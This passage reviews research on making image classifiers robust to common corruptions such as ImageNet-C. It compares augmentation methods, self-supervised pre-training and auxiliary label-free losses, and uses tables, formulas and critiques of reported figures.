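|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| Suppress and Diversify | 74.5 | 72.4 | 78.2 | 71.3 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 70.3 |
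| AugMix with Suppress and Diversify | 74.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 68.3 |

On ImageNet-C, the new method lowered the mCE by 4.3 points on its own and by 4.7 points when added to AugMix, so the gains were additive. Clean accuracy fell by more than a point in both cases. This experiment started from a network that still made many errors, unlike the proposed pairing of AugMix and rotation prediction on CIFAR-10.

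The AugMix-trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2020) released with their code has an mCE of 65.3% and a clean accuracy of 77.53% after 180 passes through the training data. It does better on both measures than the combined method in the table. The training recipes differ, so Yang and colleagues' method might still improve a well-trained AugMix network, but both it and rotation prediction would need to be tested on one.

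Yang and colleagues also started eight test-time adaptation methods from their network. Accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 improved with all eight, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Better training can therefore still help a network that later adapts to its test images. No one has tested whether rotation prediction would also help such a network.

### When augmentation resembles the test

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues kept the benchmark's corruptions out of AugMix, as the benchmark's rule requires. They removed the contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout operations from their initial list and added no noise or blur. The remaining operations can still produce images similar to those the benchmark's corruptions produce. AugMix blends shifted copies of an image, and the result looks like motion blur. Mintun and colleagues also point out that solarising and impulse noise both add bright pixels.

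An augmentation that resembles a corruption can help even without updating the network's weights. In one test, Mintun and colleagues kept a trained network's weights fixed and only recalculated its batch-normalisation statistics from augmented images. The error on a corruption still correlated strongly with how closely the augmentation resembled it. An augmentation might therefore improve a benchmark score partly by adjusting the scale of the network's activations, without teaching it new features.

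Suppress and Diversify is a more recent example of a method whose gain depends on the benchmark. It improves on ordinary training by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C, but by only 1.2 points on the less similar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar. When added to AugMix, it improves results by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but worsens them by 0.6 points on ImageNet-C-bar. The method uses corrupted images to select filters, so the resemblance of these images to ImageNet-C is a plausible reason for the difference, although Yang and colleagues report gains whichever transformations they used for this step. For ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, however, the improvement was about 3 points on both benchmarks.

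They also summarise robustness by averaging four benchmarks, but two of those apply the same fifteen corruptions to different photographs, so the average counts these familiar corruptions twice.

Results were weaker on real weather than on artificial corruptions. Yang and colleagues tested six segmentation networks on street scenes photographed in fog, rain or snow, or at night. The average score rose by 3.8 points for one network and 1.6 for another, but changed by no more than 0.3 points for the other four. On artificially corrupted street scenes, the same six networks improved by 3.0 to 6.3 points.

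Training on images that resemble the expected corruptions can help someone building a system. A company whose cameras produce motion blur, for example, has good reason to train on images that look motion-blurred, but the resulting score doesn't reliably predict how the system will handle a dirty lens. The gain from rotation prediction depends less on this resemblance, but it is also much smaller.

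### Pre-training without labels

Much of the evidence on self-supervised pre-training concerns contrastive learning and related methods, which match different views of the same image. Joint training with rotation prediction uses a different task and schedule, so these results can only suggest how it might affect robustness.

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) makes an important distinction between corruption that appears after pre-training and corruption in the pre-training images themselves. Its measure of robustness is the share of accuracy that a network loses:

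$$\Delta = \frac{\text{accuracy on original images} - \text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{accuracy on original images}}.$$

The experiments used ResNet-50 networks pre-trained on clean ImageNet photographs and kept their features fixed. The networks classified pictures from five other datasets by comparing each picture's features with those of labelled examples. The corruptions made the images much darker or lighter, shuffled large pieces of each image, or shuffled the pixels within each piece. On average, two supervised networks lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy, while nine self-supervised ones lost between 32.8% and 36.5%.

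This relative measure can favour a weak network. On CIFAR-10, a masked autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images, lost 20.0% of its accuracy when the images were corrupted, while a supervised vision transformer lost 25.0%. But the autoencoder's accuracy on clean images was only 77.1%, and it averaged 61.6% on the corrupted images, compared with 71.5% for the supervised network.

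Shuffling every image in the same way is also very different from adding noise or fog. In *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023) tested six self-supervised ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-C. They froze each network's features and trained a linear classifier on clean, labelled photographs.

They list mCEs of 70.5% to 76.0% for the self-supervised networks and 76.7% for an ordinary supervised ResNet-50, which makes self-supervision look slightly better. However, the self-supervised figures appear to be plain error rates, not errors divided by AlexNet's. For example, Barlow Twins, one of the six networks, is listed at 46% for brightness. If that were a corruption error, its actual error would be 46% of AlexNet's 56.5%, or 26.0%. It is very unlikely that the network would make fewer errors on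 these corrupted photographs than on clean ones, where its error is 28.2%.

An ordinary ResNet-50 has an average error of about 61% on corrupted images. If the results are read as plain error rates, all six self-supervised networks did worse by roughly ten points or more. They lost about 58% to 65% of their clean accuracy, compared with about 49% for the supervised network. The comparison is rough because the supervised result comes from another paper and covers fifteen corruptions instead of nineteen. Still, the difference is in the opposite direction from the 2022 result and does not support the idea that contrastive pre-training generally protects against common corruptions.

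### Learning from damaged images

The 2022 paper *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* found that contrastive learning lost more accuracy than supervised training when the pre-training images themselves were corrupted. On CIFAR-10, supervised training lost an average of 16.7% of its accuracy when these images were lightened or shuffled, while four self-supervised methods lost 20.3% to 25.2%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a contrastive method called MoCo lost 28.0%, again more than supervised training. The paper gives the supervised loss in that test as 6.65%, but the eight individual losses it lists average 11.0%.

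Part of the problem was that images were shuffled before they were cropped. Contrastive learning relies on random crops, and crops of a shuffled image no longer share a consistent layout. Cropping before shuffling raised MoCo's accuracy in one test from 65.4% to 77.6%, compared with 82.6% without shuffling. However, MoCo was more robust than supervised training when generated images replaced the CIFAR-10 training photographs, losing 0.93% of its accuracy on average compared with 7.71% for supervised training.

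*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared two families of self-supervised methods on corrupted ImageNet photographs. Reconstruction methods, such as masked autoencoders (MAE), predict missing or altered pixels. Joint-embedding methods, such as BYOL and DINO, match the features of different views of the same image. The table shows how much accuracy each network lost, in percent, when corruption severity increased from 1 to 5.

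| Corruption | MAE | DINO | BYOL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pixelation | 27.9 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 27.3 | 12.7 | 16.1 |
| Zoom blur | 20.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Average | 25.1 | 10.5 | 12.4 |

Van Assel and colleagues applied a fixed corruption to each image in the dataset, so the networks also learned from corrupted photographs. Their figures therefore don't measure how a network trained on clean photographs reacts to unexpected noise. The same limit applies to their finding that SimCLR, a contrastive method, was much more sensitive to corruption than supervised training. On CIFAR-10 images with fog or frost, SimCLR's accuracy could fall from about 80% to 40% as severity increased, while supervised accuracy stayed fairly stable. This agrees with the 2022 result for corrupted pre-training images and doesn't contradict the 2022 result for corruption that appears after pre-training.

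Van Assel and colleagues explain the difference between the two families with a linear model. Each image has some useful components and some that contain only noise, and the augmentation adds noise of the same kind, scaled by a factor α. The simplest case has unlimited data and no other augmentation. If s is the variance of the weakest useful component and v is the variance of the strongest noise component, their conditions for ignoring the noise reduce to

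$$\alpha^2 > \frac{v}{s} - 1 \quad \text{(reconstruction)}, \qquad \alpha^2 > 0 \quad \text{(joint embedding)}.$$

A reconstruction model has to reproduce whatever varies most in the image, even if that is noise. If the noise has four times the variance of the useful component, reconstruction needs matching noise in the augmentation with α² above 3, while joint embedding needs only a little. When the noise is weaker than the useful components, reconstruction needs no matching augmentation. Supervised learning with enough data doesn't need it in either case, because the model learns from the labels which differences between images to ignore.

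The theory covers only linear models, but matching the augmentation to the corruption also helped in experiments with deep networks. When the training and test images both had the strongest fog, adding some fog to the augmentation raised the accuracy of VICReg, another joint-embedding method, from 43.5% to 70.9%. Matching the augmentation requires knowing the corruption in advance, which a source-only defence is meant to avoid.

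*Ditch the Denoiser* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained DINOv2 on noisy photographs and found that more images and longer training reduced the damage from mild noise but never restored the accuracy reached with clean photographs. Training first on denoised images and then on noisy ones helped. Combining this order with an additional loss that kept the features close to those of the denoised images raised accuracy on ImageNet with extreme Gaussian noise by 4.8%.

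### Large models change too much at once

The best ImageNet-C scores for self-supervised learning come from much larger models. DINOv2's mCE is 28.2%, compared with 65.3% for the released AugMix ResNet-50. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that DINOv2's successor was the most robust model on ImageNet-C in the paper's own comparison. The new model also beat DINOv2 by 10% on artistic renditions of objects, 6% on sketches, and 13% on ObjectNet, a set of difficult photographs.

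Using a large self-supervised model may give far more robustness than adding a rotation head to a small classifier. But its score doesn't show whether an ordinary classifier would become more robust by learning an auxiliary task from its own labelled images, because the large model also differs from an ordinary ResNet-50 in size, architecture, training images and augmentation. Its web images may also include the kinds of corruption used in the test. And because self-supervision comes before the labelled task, the score is weak evidence about training on both together.

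Differences in the amount of data can confound the comparison even in much smaller experiments. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, Navarro, Watanabe and colleagues (2021) trained one network to detect pneumonia using 1% of a set of labelled X-rays. They pre-trained another on jigsaw puzzles made from the other 99%, then fine-tuned it on the same labelled 1%. The second network was more accurate under all seven corruptions tested. The researchers attribute this partly to the jigsaw task and partly to the larger number of images the network had seen, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

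A smaller experiment in the 2022 paper comes closer to source-only joint training. It added a label-free term to the ordinary classification loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the same images for both. The term rewards the network for spreading its features out:

$$U = -\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,x_1}\Big[e^{-2\lVert f(x_0) - f(x_1)\rVert^2}\Big],$$

where f(x₀) and f(x₁) are the features of two images, scaled to length 1. Contrastive networks tend to spread their features more than supervised ones, which pull images of the same class close together. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a weight of 0.01 on the new term.

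| Test images | Labels only | With the spreading term |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean | 94.18 | 94.21 |
| Strong gamma distortion | 72.85 | 74.47 |
| Pixels shuffled within pieces | 37.85 | 42.22 |
| Pieces shuffled | 39.70 | 44.34 |

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* tested a label-free loss term that pushes features apart. It used three corruptions, including gamma distortion, which changes each pixel's brightness along a curve. Adding the term improved accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 points on the corrupted images and hardly changed it on the clean ones. Reversing the term's sign, so that training pulled the features together, lowered accuracy on all three corruptions. The data, network and augmentation stayed the same, so this is better evidence for a label-free loss than the score of any large pre-trained model. However, the paper gives no spread between runs for these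 results and did not test noise, blur or fog.
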